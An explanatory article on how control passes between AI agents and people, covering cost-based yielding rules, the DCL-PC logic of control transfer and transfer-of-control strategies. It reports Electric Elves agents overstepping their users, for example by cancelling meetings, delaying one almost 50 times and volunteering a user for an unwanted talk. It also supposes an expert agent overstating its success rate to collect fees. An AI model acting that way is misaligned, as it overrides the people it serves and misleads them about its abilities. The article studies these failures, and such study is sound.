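# Control allocation among AI agents: how yielding and requesting control can be modelled and learned

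## What does it mean for one agent to hold control and pass it on?

Control allocation among AI agents is the problem of deciding which agent chooses the next action when several could. An agent here is anything that observes a situation and acts on it, such as a robot, a program that plays a game, a language model that edits files or, in some models, a person. The problem is older than language models. Roboticists and computer scientists have long studied it as adjustable autonomy, and the statistical rule for when a classifier should decline to answer goes back to work by Chow in 1957. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write that an agent in the middle of a task can act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. They also observe that people tend to specify the result they want from an agent much more clearly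 than the authority it has while it works.

A programmer might give a bug to a cheap coding model, which reads the code, tries a repair and runs the tests, but the tests fail. A stronger and more expensive model is available. The cheap model holds control, the right to choose the action that takes effect at a given moment, as long as it picks the next edit. It yields if it lets the stronger model pick instead, and the moment when control passes is a handover ("handoff" in many papers). Once the stronger model has found the fault and only routine work remains, the cheap model may request control, or claim the choice back. The cheap model is the novice, the agent that holds control by default, and the stronger one is the expert, which is more capable but costs more. The coordination policy is the rule that decides which of them acts in each situation. Programmers already make this decision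 by hand. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) describes coding tools, such as Codex and Claude Code, in which a typed command switches to a stronger or weaker model mid-task.

Control can change hands many times within one task. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) describes RouteRLT, a robot system in which a general-purpose model acts by default. Specialists for particular phases of the task can take control, give it up and return later. Control is exclusive, so exactly one agent's choice reaches the motors at any moment.

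### Advice, division of labour and delegation

An agent that takes advice keeps control. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes how a cheaper model can consult a stronger one in the middle of a task. The stronger model receives the whole transcript and returns a plan or a correction as text. It has no tools, so it cannot edit a file or run a test, and the cheaper model carries on with the task. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* covers both passing control on and keeping it. In a handoff, a specialist takes over the conversation for that branch of the work. Alternatively, a manager calls the specialist as a tool and still writes the reply itself.

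*Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024) describes a learning agent that can question the agent it works with. One kind of respondent knows the whole shared system and can name the best action, even if that action looks wrong in the short run. Another kind knows only its own part of the system. In either case the learner keeps control, because it decides what to do with the answer. But a learner that always follows the advice has in effect given up control to its adviser.

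Splitting a task in advance is different from handing over control. If a manager assigns the tests to one model and the repair to another before work starts, each model controls its own part throughout, whatever happens along the way. A handover depends on what has happened so far, as when the cheap model yields because its repair failed. Many systems do both, with a fixed division at the start and handovers within the parts.

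Delegation is broader than any of these. It means giving another agent a task or decision together with the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition also requires clear roles and boundaries, clear intent and a way to establish trust between the parties. In the coding case, authority would be permission to change the repository, responsibility would be the duty to get the bug fixed, and accountability would be having to answer for the repair if it breaks something else. These need not be transferred together. For example, a model can choose a single edit and then return control without taking responsibility for fixing the bug.

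The distinction matters in practice when delegation runs through several agents. Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B passes part of the job to C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B give C only the permissions it needs for its part, such as read access to certain rows of a database, to limit the damage from a fault or break-in at the end of the chain. Accountability is harder to pass along, because A may have no agreement with C. They therefore propose that B monitor C and sign a report on its work, while A checks whether B is a competent monitor. A then doesn't have to assess C directly, but still has to decide whether to trust B.

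### What a model of control has to settle

Anyone modelling handovers has to specify who decides when control changes hands. It may be the agent in control, as when the coding model decides by itself to give up on a bug. It may be the other agent, as when a supervisor takes over. It may also be a third party, such as the programmer who types the command to change models, or a separate program that sends each piece of work to one model or another. Or both agents may choose at the same time, one whether to ask and the other whether to step in, so that the outcome depends on both choices.

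The decision to transfer control also depends on what the decider can observe. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a coordination policy that observes the current situation and the novice's internal computations, but not the expert's. This is realistic because the expert may be a person or a commercial model behind an interface. As a result, the decider may have good evidence that the novice is struggling but very little about whether the expert would do better.

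Passing control also has costs. In *Problem setting*, from the documentation of duo-ai, a software package for pairs of agents, the reward at each step is the task reward, minus a query cost if the expert acts and minus a switching cost if control has just changed hands. Tomašev and colleagues use a broader notion of cost that includes negotiation, checking the finished work and the computation needed to decide whether to delegate. For short, routine tasks with little at stake, these costs can exceed the value of the task, and the agent should just do the task.

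The last modelling choice is whether the agents share a goal. Mirsky and colleagues note that the aims of people and agents who work together may coincide, partly overlap or conflict. If the agents share a goal, control should go to whoever will use it best, after accounting for any downsides. If they don't, each agent must also consider what the other would do with control.

### Decision processes, games and Q-learning

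A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the position of a self-driving vehicle and the health of a patient as examples of states, and a direction of travel and a choice of medication as examples of actions. Each action brings a numerical reward. A discount factor below 1 usually makes later rewards count for less than early ones. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. The value of a policy in a given state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it follows the policy from that state on.

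Handovers fit this model easily. The state can include the code, the test results and who holds control, with only two possible actions, "the novice acts" and "the expert acts". The coordination policy is then an ordinary policy, and the two agents are part of its environment. However, the decider often sees only part of the state, in which case the process is called partially observable.

If someone knows all the probabilities and rewards, a computer can calculate the best policy. Usually nobody does, and the agent has to learn from experience. Q-learning is a standard method for this. It keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each action in each state, and corrects the estimate after every step. In the form that Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the correction is:

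new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward + discount × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Suppose an agent estimates the value of yielding at 4 when a repair has just failed. It yields, receives a reward of −2, and reaches a state where it values the best action at 9. Without discounting, this experience gives yielding a value of −2 + 9 = 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 4 to 7, which makes it 4.3. Further experiences of the same kind move the estimate closer to 7.

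According to Ding, the estimates converge to the true values in a finite, discounted process with bounded rewards, provided that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The second condition is awkward for handovers because an agent must yield to learn what yielding is worth, and each trial with the expert costs money.

When several agents learn or choose at once, the model becomes a Markov game, in which each agent has its own actions and rewards. Each agent's rewards depend on the other agents' policies, so its best policy can only be defined relative to theirs. The usual substitute for a single best policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Some players can represent people. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) studies games between AI agents that maximise expected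 reward and simulated people whose choices follow prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

Two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each can go or give way. If one goes and the other gives way, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go, they collide and lose 5 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. It is an equilibrium for the left robot to go and the right one to give way, because either robot would do worse if it alone changed its action. The reverse is also an equilibrium. Each robot prefers the equilibrium in which it goes first, and the definition of equilibrium alone does not determine which one they should play.

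### When a single yield pays

The simplest rule for yielding needs none of this machinery. Let a task be worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The novice succeeds with probability 0.6, the expert with probability 0.9, and calling the expert costs 2. If the novice keeps control, the expected result is 6. If it yields, the result is 9 minus 2, or 7. Yielding buys an expected gain of 3 for a price of 2, so the novice should yield. More generally, with *p* for the novice's own chance of success, it should yield when

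10 × (0.9 − *p*) > 2, that is, when *p* < 0.7.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved a rule of this form for cascades, in which a classifier can pass an input on to a second one that uses more compute. The best policy passes the input on exactly when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for calling it. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, stated the rule more generally, in terms of each agent's expected loss. They also distinguished deferring to an expert from rejecting a case, where the model declines to answer and the decision doesn't depend on how well anyone else will handle it.

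The threshold of 0.7 therefore applies only to this particular expert. Many systems nonetheless consider only the novice's confidence and yield when it falls below a fixed level. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works well when the expert is about equally reliable on everything, but can fail badly when the expert is a specialist. Suppose the novice has a 0.5 chance of fixing a fault in the user interface, and the expert, who specialises in databases, has only a 0.3 chance. A novice that yields below 0.7 then lowers the expected value from 5 to 1, because the expert's expected 3 is reduced by the 2 deducted for yielding.

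Even in its full form, the rule covers only a single choice between agents whose abilities are known, and most of the subject's difficulty lies in what it leaves out. For example, it ignores later steps. If the novice can try first and call the expert only after a visible failure, and the failed attempt does no harm, the expected value is 6 from the novice's own attempt plus 0.4 × 7 from the rescue, or 8.8. That is better than yielding at once, so the one-step rule gives the wrong answer. But a failed attempt may leave a mess, or show that the task was harder than it looked. If the expert's chance of success after the failure is below 0.45, yielding at once is better. This is a real concern, since Ganz and colleagues found that strong coding models that inherited the full record of a weaker model's work closed less than half of the quality gap between the two.

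A penalty for switching also shifts the threshold. If every change of control carries a penalty of 1.5 on top of the expert's fee, a novice in control should yield only below 0.55, and a novice that has yielded should take control back only above 0.85. Between those values, the agent in control should keep it.

The novice also has to estimate the two chances of success, 0.6 for itself and 0.9 for the expert. Its confidence may mislead it under distribution shift, when the situations it meets differ from those it was trained on. The expert's chance is harder still to judge, because the most direct way to find out how the expert would do on this task is to call it, which already incurs the penalty for calling. Small errors near the threshold do little harm. A novice that yields when its own chance is 0.72 loses only 0.2 in expectation, whereas one that yields at 0.95 loses 2.5.

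The rule also assumes that the expert always responds. If the expert responds to only seven in ten requests, and an unanswered request carries no penalty but leaves the task undone, yielding is worth 4.9 on average, so the novice should keep control.

Finally, the expert may have aims of its own. If it earns the fee of 2 whether or not it succeeds, it has reason to claim a 0.9 chance of success when the true figure is 0.75. A novice that believes the claim ends up with 5.5 instead of the 6 it could have had. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which the party that takes on a task has different motives from the party that assigned it and may hold back information. Tomašev and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as AI agents come to act for different people and organisations. The novice therefore needs to know what the expert gains from taking over, as well as how good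 it is.

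## What can agents achieve together by giving control away?

The rule for a single yield compares how well two agents would do a task, so it applies only when both are allowed to do it, and often they aren't. A coding model can't repair a database, however capable it is, unless someone gives it write access. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2005), in *On the Dynamics of Delegation, Cooperation, and Control*, proposed a logic for these permissions, and van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2010), in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, developed it in full. The logic, called DCL-PC, describes what each agent or group can bring about with the rights it holds, and how that changes when one agent passes a right to another.

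### Variables and their owners

DCL-PC models the world as a finite set of variables that are each true or false. Every variable belongs to exactly one agent, and only that agent can set its value. Several agents can therefore hold control at once, each over its own variables, whereas in the coding case one agent at a time chose the next edit. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge took the idea of single ownership from MOCHA, a program for verifying multi-agent systems, whose users name one controlling agent for every variable.

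Suppose two agents run a water tank with an inlet valve, a pump and a drain. The variable *v* is true if the inlet is open, *p* if the pump is running and *d* if the drain is open. Agent 1 owns *v*, and agent 2 owns *p* and *d*. At the start the inlet is closed, the pump is off and the drain is open. The tank fills when the inlet is open, the pump is running and the drain is closed, written *v* ∧ *p* ∧ ¬*d*, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

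Filling the tank requires opening the inlet, starting the pump and closing the drain. Agent 1 controls only the inlet and agent 2 controls only the pump and the drain, so neither can fill the tank alone. If agent 1 gives control of the inlet to agent 2, agent 2 controls all three variables and can fill the tank. A single transfer from agent 2 to agent 1 isn't enough, because agent 1 would still lack control of either the pump or the drain.

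| Transfer from the starting position | Can agent 1 fill the tank alone? | Can agent 2? | Can they do it together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Yes |
| Agent 1 gives the inlet to agent 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 gives only the pump to agent 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Agent 2 gives the pump and the drain to agent 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

### Statements about ability and statements about transfer

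DCL-PC adds two kinds of statement to ordinary logic. The first kind describes what a group can do with the variables it already owns. The formula ◇{1,2} φ means that agents 1 and 2 can set their variables so that φ becomes true while every other variable stays the same. At the start of the example, ◇{1,2} (*v* ∧ *p* ∧ ¬*d*) is true, but the same formula with ◇{1} or ◇{2} is false.

The other kind concerns transfers. The formula ⟨1 ⇝ᵥ 2⟩ φ means that agent 1 can give *v* to agent 2, and that φ is true afterwards. Agent 1 must own *v*, and the transfer changes only the owner, so a closed valve is still closed when it changes hands. The successful transfer in the example combines both kinds:

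⟨1 ⇝ᵥ 2⟩ ◇{2} (*v* ∧ *p* ∧ ¬*d*)

"Can" is weak here, because ◇ means only that the group can make something true if everyone else leaves their variables alone. Suppose the drain had been closed from the start. Agent 1 could then fill the tank after receiving only the pump, but agent 2 would still own the drain and could open it. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge express a stronger ability with □, which means that something stays true whatever the named agents do with their variables. The formula ◇{1} □{2} (*v* ∧ *p* ∧ ¬*d*) means that agent 1 has a choice that fills the tank whatever agent 2 does. It is false as long as agent 2 owns the drain.

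Transfers can also be combined into small programs whose steps run in sequence, conditionally or repeatedly. Van der Hoek and colleagues use such programs to model requests for control. In their model, several agents in a circle share one resource, and each raises a flag to request it. Whoever holds the resource passes it to the next agent whose flag is up. An agent with a raised flag is certain to have the resource once each of the other agents has had its turn to pass it on. This guarantee depends on every holder following the program, because raising a flag does not take the resource from its holder.

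### Pooling control in one agent

In the tank example, the two agents can fill the tank together no matter who owns what. Van der Hoek and colleagues state the general result that, for every member of a group, the group can bring about a goal by setting its variables jointly if and only if its members can hand variables to that member so that it can bring about the goal alone.

If a group can reach the goal with a joint setting, the other members can give everything they own to the chosen member, who can then make the same setting. Conversely, the chosen member can only own what the group already owned, so the group could have made any setting that member makes.

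Transfers therefore reduce the number of agents that have to act, but don't extend what a group can do to the world. This can still be very useful, because a single owner doesn't have to agree on a setting with anyone, and no former owner can undo its work. The logic doesn't model the effort of reaching agreement, so it doesn't distinguish two agents who coordinate perfectly from one who acts alone.

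The result holds only for goals about the values of variables, not for goals that mention ownership. For example, the two agents can together achieve "the tank is filling and agent 1 still owns the inlet" from the starting position, but no transfer would let agent 2 achieve it alone, because agent 2 would have to own the inlet to open it.

Pooling can also defeat safeguards that rely on divided control. Suppose deleting a company's backups requires two keys, and the company gives one to each of two agents. If the agents can give their keys away, one transfer lets a single agent delete them, so the safeguard works only if something restricts transfers.

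### First-order and second-order control

Agent 1 decides both whether the inlet is open and whether agent 2 will be able to fill the tank alone. Van der Hoek and colleagues call power over the values of variables first-order control. Second-order control is power over what other agents control, and an agent exercises it by giving variables away. Setting valves and pumps doesn't change who owns them, so agent 1 can't use first-order control to make agent 2 the owner of the inlet.

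Formally, an agent has first-order control of a statement if it can set its own variables to make the statement true and can also set them to make it false. This depends on circumstances. If the pump is already running and the drain is closed, agent 1 controls whether the tank fills, although it owns only the inlet. A broader definition, which includes second-order control, lets the agent first give any of its variables to anyone and then set the ones it has kept. The agent controls a statement in this broader sense if it can make the statement true in this way and can also make it false. The owner of the inlet therefore controls whether agent 2 owns the inlet.

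The broader definition understates what an agent can do, because it has the agent give control away before acting. The inlet starts closed and agent 1 can't open it after giving it away, so under this definition agent 1 can't bring about "the inlet is open and agent 2 owns it". A real agent would open the inlet first and then hand it over, which DCL-PC can express by putting the operators in the other order.

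An agent that gives a variable away can't take it back. The new owner can return it or pass it to someone else. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that human arrangements often work differently, since people may let someone decide on their behalf without letting that person pass the decision on. They sketch a version of the logic with one list of who can set each variable and a second, fixed list of who can reassign it. An agent with the right to reassign a variable can move it from any agent to any other, including back to itself. With the backup keys, an administrator could keep this right while the two agents could only use their keys. The proposal is a direction for research and has no substantial results so far.

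Herzig and Troquard's *Dynamic languages of propositional control for protocol specification* relaxes ownership in another way. It splits a transfer into two steps, one where an agent loses a variable and one where another agent gains it, so several agents can own the same variable. In their example, a conference chair who assigns papers to reviewers can keep the power to decide on a paper while a reviewer gains it too. Before reviewing starts, a computer can check whether the chair can assign three reviewers to every paper, and no more than four papers to any reviewer, while still letting the reviewers keep acceptances to a quarter.

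### Axioms and the cost of checking

Van der Hoek and colleagues give axioms for DCL-PC and prove them sound and complete, which means that the statements derivable from them are exactly those that are true in every situation. Some axioms describe ownership. Each variable has exactly one owner, an owner can flip its variable while everything else stays the same, and no setting of variables changes who owns what. Others describe transfers. Only the owner can give a variable away, the recipient owns it afterwards, and all values and other owners stay the same. For example, if agent 1 gives the inlet to agent 2 and agent 2 gives it back, everything is as it was before.

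The completeness proof relies on the fact that any statement about a transfer has an equivalent that describes only the present. "Agent 1 can give the inlet to agent 2, who can then fill the tank" is true exactly when three conditions hold:

- agent 1 owns the inlet;
- the pump is running or belongs to agent 2;
- the drain is closed or belongs to agent 2.

The number of statements with different meanings is also finite. The tank has 8 possible settings, and three variables can be divided between two agents in 8 ways, which makes 64 situations. A statement's meaning is determined by the situations in which it is true, so there are 2⁶⁴ different meanings.

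A computer can't search through them all, but it doesn't have to in order to decide whether a given statement is true in a given situation (model checking) or in at least one situation (satisfiability). Both problems are PSPACE-complete, which means that a computer can solve them with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, and that they are as hard as any problem with that property. The time needed may still grow exponentially. An agent with 30 variables has over a billion possible settings, and a checker may have to go through every one, but it can discard each setting before it tries the next. Both problems are also PSPACE-complete in the older logic without transfers, so adding transfers doesn't move them into a harder class.

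This last result had a faulty proof for several years. The 2005 version of the logic came with a proof only for a restricted class of transfer programs, and the 2010 paper extended the claim to all of them. *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues, 2014) showed that the 2010 argument for model checking established only a weaker bound, that exponential time is enough. The algorithm succeeds if some guess works, but at one point it reverses the answer, and from there on it has to cover every guess. The 2014 paper then proved the original claim with a method that repeatedly splits a long series of transfers in half and reuses the same memory to check each half.

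### What the logic leaves out

Statements about a transfer program describe only the situation after the program ends. In another example from van der Hoek and colleagues, a server always wants to own one of two variables so that it can prevent both from being true at once. One of two clients owns the other variable. To swap, the server gives its variable to one client, and the other client then gives its variable to the server. The logic can be used to prove that the server again owns one variable after the swap. Between the two steps, however, it owns neither, and the clients could make both true. The server could prevent this by insisting on receiving a variable before giving its own away. Van der Hoek and colleagues list agents that act while a transfer program is running as an open problem.

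*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) models changes in agents' abilities in a world that changes over time. In one example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circle of three areas to a man called Bob. The tank is heavy, so they have to move in the same direction. One robot can only go left, which forces the pair to cross a warm balcony on the way. If that robot gains the ability to go right, they can reach Bob in one step. If the other robot then loses the ability to go left until they arrive, the tank can't end up on the balcony first. Unlike a transfer in DCL-PC, granting an ability here doesn't take it from another agent. The grant also comes from outside, so no robot chooses to make it.

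Checking a statement in this logic takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some change of limited size would make a given statement true is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The comparison with DCL-PC is less favourable to this logic than it looks, because the input here lists every state of the world. Thirty true-or-false variables could produce over a billion states, whereas a DCL-PC model lists only the variables, their values and their owners.

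DCL-PC also treats all owners as equally competent. Any agent that owns the pump can start it with certainty and without penalty. The logic can't express that the pump fails one time in ten, or that one agent would run it better than another, which is the usual reason for a novice to yield to an expert. Agents can also transfer control any number of times without penalty, and the recipient can't refuse.

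The agents also have no preferences. If agent 1 wanted to keep the tank empty, it could still give the inlet to agent 2, but it would have no reason to. Boolean games partly fill this gap by giving the owners of variables goals and costs. *Endogenous games with goals* (2013) describes a version whose payoffs make an agent always prefer reaching its goal to saving on costs. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023) uses such games to study the principal-agent problem. In *A Logic of Games and Propositional Control*, Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) added preferences to the older logic on which DCL-PC builds. But ownership in their models is fixed, so an agent that prefers a full tank can't give up its valve to get one.

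## When should an agent hand over a decision that the other may not take in time?

In DCL-PC, the new owner can use a variable as soon as it is transferred. In practice, an agent may yield to someone who is in a meeting or never reads the message, and it then has to decide how long to wait. Early research on adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies how much it decides for itself, mostly assumed that people answer promptly. Some rules passed a decision to a person when doing so had a better expected result, others when the agent was uncertain or a mistake could do serious harm. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, pointed out that under such rules the agent chose only once, either to decide alone or to ask and wait.

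They proposed that the agent plan a whole sequence of handovers, called a transfer-of-control strategy. One such strategy, written H(5)A, is to ask the human user (H), wait up to five minutes, then have the agent (A) decide alone. A strategy can also include a step D, which gains time by changing what teammates expect, for example by telling them that a meeting will start late. The sequence ends as soon as whoever holds control makes the decision. Unlike a former owner in DCL-PC, the agent can always reclaim the decision.

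### What a strategy is worth

If the agent asks the user and takes control back after *T* minutes, the expected utility of the strategy is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) × [*Q*ᵤ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *P*(*T*)] × [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

*Q*ᵤ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of the user's decision and of the agent's. Each is an average over the possible decisions, weighted by their likelihood, so an agent that rarely errs can still score badly if its errors are serious. *P*(*T*) is the probability that the user has answered by time *T*, and *p*(*t*) is the corresponding probability density, which describes how likely an answer is around each time *t*. *W*(*t*) is the harm done by leaving the decision open until *t*. For a meeting, this is mainly the time other people waste waiting in the room. *W*(*t*) never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline.

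The integral covers the cases in which the user answers in time, and the last term covers those in which the agent decides at time *T*, after the wait has already harmed the team. Setting *T* to zero gives "decide alone", and letting it grow without limit gives "ask and wait indefinitely". Longer strategies add one term for each step.

### The best moment to take control back

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. The user takes five minutes to answer on average, which is what Scerri and colleagues estimated for people at their desks, and is as likely to answer in any one minute as in any other. The cost of waiting *t* minutes is e^(0.15*t*) − 1, which comes to 1.1 after five minutes, 3.5 after ten and 19 after twenty.

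| Agent takes control back after | Chance that the agent has to decide | Expected cost of waiting | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (decides alone) | 100% | 0 | 6.00 |
| 5 minutes | 37% | 0.66 | 7.86 |
| 11 minutes | 11% | 1.27 | 8.29 |
| 20 minutes | 2% | 1.90 | 8.03 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.33 | 7.66 |
| Never | 0% | 3.00 | 7.00 |

Differentiating the formula with respect to *T* gives the best moment. The agent should take control back when

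chance of an answer per minute × (*Q*ᵤ − *Q*ₐ) = rate at which the cost of waiting is rising.

The left side is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 a minute. The cost of waiting rises by 0.15 a minute at first, but that rate reaches 0.8 after about 11 minutes. Until then, the benefit of waiting another minute exceeds the added cost.

In this example, waiting indefinitely is only slightly better than deciding alone, and the result depends heavily on how quickly the user responds. If the user took seven minutes on average, the expected cost of waiting indefinitely would be infinite without a deadline, because the cost would grow faster than the chance of getting no response would shrink. The best strategy with a time limit would still be worth 7.5. If the average were an hour, as estimated for people who receive the request on a handheld device, the agent shouldn't ask at all, because the left side would be 0.07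 a minute, less than the cost of even the first minute.

The agent doesn't always need a time limit. If the loss from delay rose by a steady 0.5 a minute, waiting another minute would gain 0.8 and lose 0.5 however long the agent had already waited, so it should leave the decision with the user. Scerri and colleagues concluded more generally that an agent that was right to ask is right to keep waiting, provided the loss doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant. A constant chance is doubtful for people, because someone who hasn't answered for ten minutes may well have left the building. If so, an answer has become less likely and the agent should give up sooner.

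### Buying time

Suppose the user still hasn't answered after 11 minutes, and the agent can postpone the meeting by ten minutes. The penalty for waiting then rises as slowly as it did after the first minute, and the user has about ten more minutes to reply. In the example, postponing is worth about 2 more than deciding at once, so the agent should postpone if the penalty for disrupting everyone else is smaller than that.

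Postponing helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer, because a user who almost never answers won't use the extra time and one who answers quickly doesn't need it. Scerri and colleagues also proved that no fixed number of such steps is always best, since any number is optimal for some combination of costs, qualities and response times.

In randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, each with its own quality and response time, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When the penalty for waiting rose very slowly, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When the penalty rose fast, it was usually best for the agent to give that party a brief chance and then decide itself. More elaborate strategies were useful at rates in between.

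### Electric Elves

The theory grew out of failures in a real office. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using in June 2000. Each member had a software agent called Friday, which tracked its user's whereabouts through calendars, computer activity and a GPS device. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday could ask the user what to do, delay the meeting, or tell the others whether the user was coming. It also ordered lunch and took part in auctions to choose presenters for research meetings.

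The first version of Friday learned two decision trees, which are sets of branching rules, from its user's past answers. One tree chose what to do and the other chose whether to ask first. When the second tree chose to ask, Friday waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. While this version ran around the clock, one user's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired, and a third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

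The formula shows why a fixed limit could work well on some days and badly on others. In the example above, a five-minute limit is only slightly worse than the best one. But if the agent's decision is worth −20 instead of 6, because it might cancel an important meeting by mistake, the five-minute limit has an expected value of −1.7, compared with 7.7 for waiting about 25 minutes.

The second version replaced the trees with a Markov decision process. Its state included the time, the user's location, any answer so far, and whether Friday had already delayed the meeting, which gave about 2,800 states per meeting. Under one resulting policy, if the user was absent five minutes before the meeting, Friday asked them what to do. It waited when the meeting was due to start, and if the user still hadn't come five minutes later, it delayed the meeting by 15 minutes. If the user moved or answered, Friday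 switched to the best action for the new state. The process also penalized every delay and allowed at most three, so one long postponement scored better than several short ones.

When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling, Friday's policy had it ask the user most often when the penalty was moderate. With a low penalty, Friday could delay a meeting without much risk, and with a high one it could safely leave the schedule alone.

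Users could also impose hard limits. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required their agents to consult them in particular situations. Ten such constraints, pooled from all the users, removed 1,180 of 2,760 states from consideration and cut the time to compute a policy by 28%.

About ten people used the system heavily until December 2000. Chalupsky and colleagues counted 1,128 monitored meetings. The group rescheduled 285 of them, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. Scerri and colleagues reported nearly 700 monitored meetings over seven months and said most users had about half of their meetings delayed. The counts differ, so the exact shares are uncertain, but in both, the agents often acted alone and people regularly intervened. In the auctions, the agents chose the presenter six times out of eight.

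The strongest evidence for the second version is that it never repeated the serious mistakes of the first. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. However, the users included the people who built the system, and no comparable group worked without it. The researchers also couldn't establish that the decisions were the best possible, because user feedback was too subjective. Some users came to meetings a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't declare them late. A retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), also titled *Electric Elves*, lists privacy and the social norms of the office among the project's main lessons.

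The formula also predicted which strategies the second version would follow. For a small meeting with the user in the office, it gave deciding alone a value of 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely −277, and asking with a time limit 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking with a time limit was worth no more than deciding alone. The policies largely matched these rankings, but they often delayed the meeting before asking, which the formula didn't capture. In the auctions, where costs and response times hardly varied, three lines of code for "wait, then decide" closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the full decision process. Planning over many states is therefore worthwhile only if the situation changes from one decision to the next.

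### Permissions, tools and actions that can't be undone

Friday had few ways to do lasting damage, whereas current agents can delete files, spend money and send messages to strangers. Mirsky and colleagues still see transfer-of-control strategies as a basis for deciding when such agents should act, ask or return control. But they argue that the models must also account for uncertain tool outcomes, reversibility and permissions, as well as whether a person is available.

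Every strategy that ends in A assumes that the agent is permitted to make the decision itself. A coding agent that lacks permission to release software can't make that decision when the user doesn't reply. It can only get more time, ask someone else or stop. The formula also treats the agent's decision as instantaneous and final. If a payment request might fail or go through twice, the agent needs time to check what happened, and the harm from waiting keeps growing during the check.

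Reversibility can change the best strategy. Suppose the user in the worked example can correct the agent's decision afterwards, and the only loss from doing so is 1 unit of value. Acting at once and accepting a later correction is then worth at least 9, more than the 8.29 from the best time limit. Scerri and colleagues mentioned reversible decisions only as future work. If the agent can't undo an action, the possible harm lowers *Q*ₐ, and the agent should wait longer or never act alone.

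*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent escalate to a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds its budget. For long tasks, the agent can pause, notify the person and resume once they approve. But the rule ignores how long an answer will take, so in effect the agent asks and waits indefinitely. That may be right before deleting a database, but when the agent is merely unsure about a cheap, reversible step, it could stall as the first version of Friday did.

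Taking control back is also harder when work is under way. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that a system must settle whether an interrupted agent aborts immediately or finishes its current step, and how to roll back what it has just done. In the model of Scerri and colleagues, no action starts until someone decides, so a change of control never interrupts one.

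Even an available person may not help much. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests burden people, and that escalation fails if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge. The designers of Electric Elves assumed that any answer from the user was correct. This is plausible when the agent asks whether the user will attend a meeting, but much less so when it asks whether a long code change is safe.

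### One person and several waiting agents

Scerri and colleagues treated each decision in isolation, though they noted that a user who is sent many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this case in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In their model, several agents each lack one piece of information and can ask the same person, who is available only some of the time. An agent can search for the information, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

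How much an agent loses by waiting depends on what else it could be doing. An agent with nothing left to do may do better to search before it asks, whereas one with other work may do better to ask at once and work while it waits. In one numerical example, one extra unit of work raises from 0.5 to 0.75 the probability that the person has to answer, even though the agent behaves optimally.

Which task the person should answer first depends on the whole group of tasks. In another example, task A is urgent but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, while task B is less urgent and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because a successful search leaves the person free for the third task. No score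 computed separately for each task can produce both orders.

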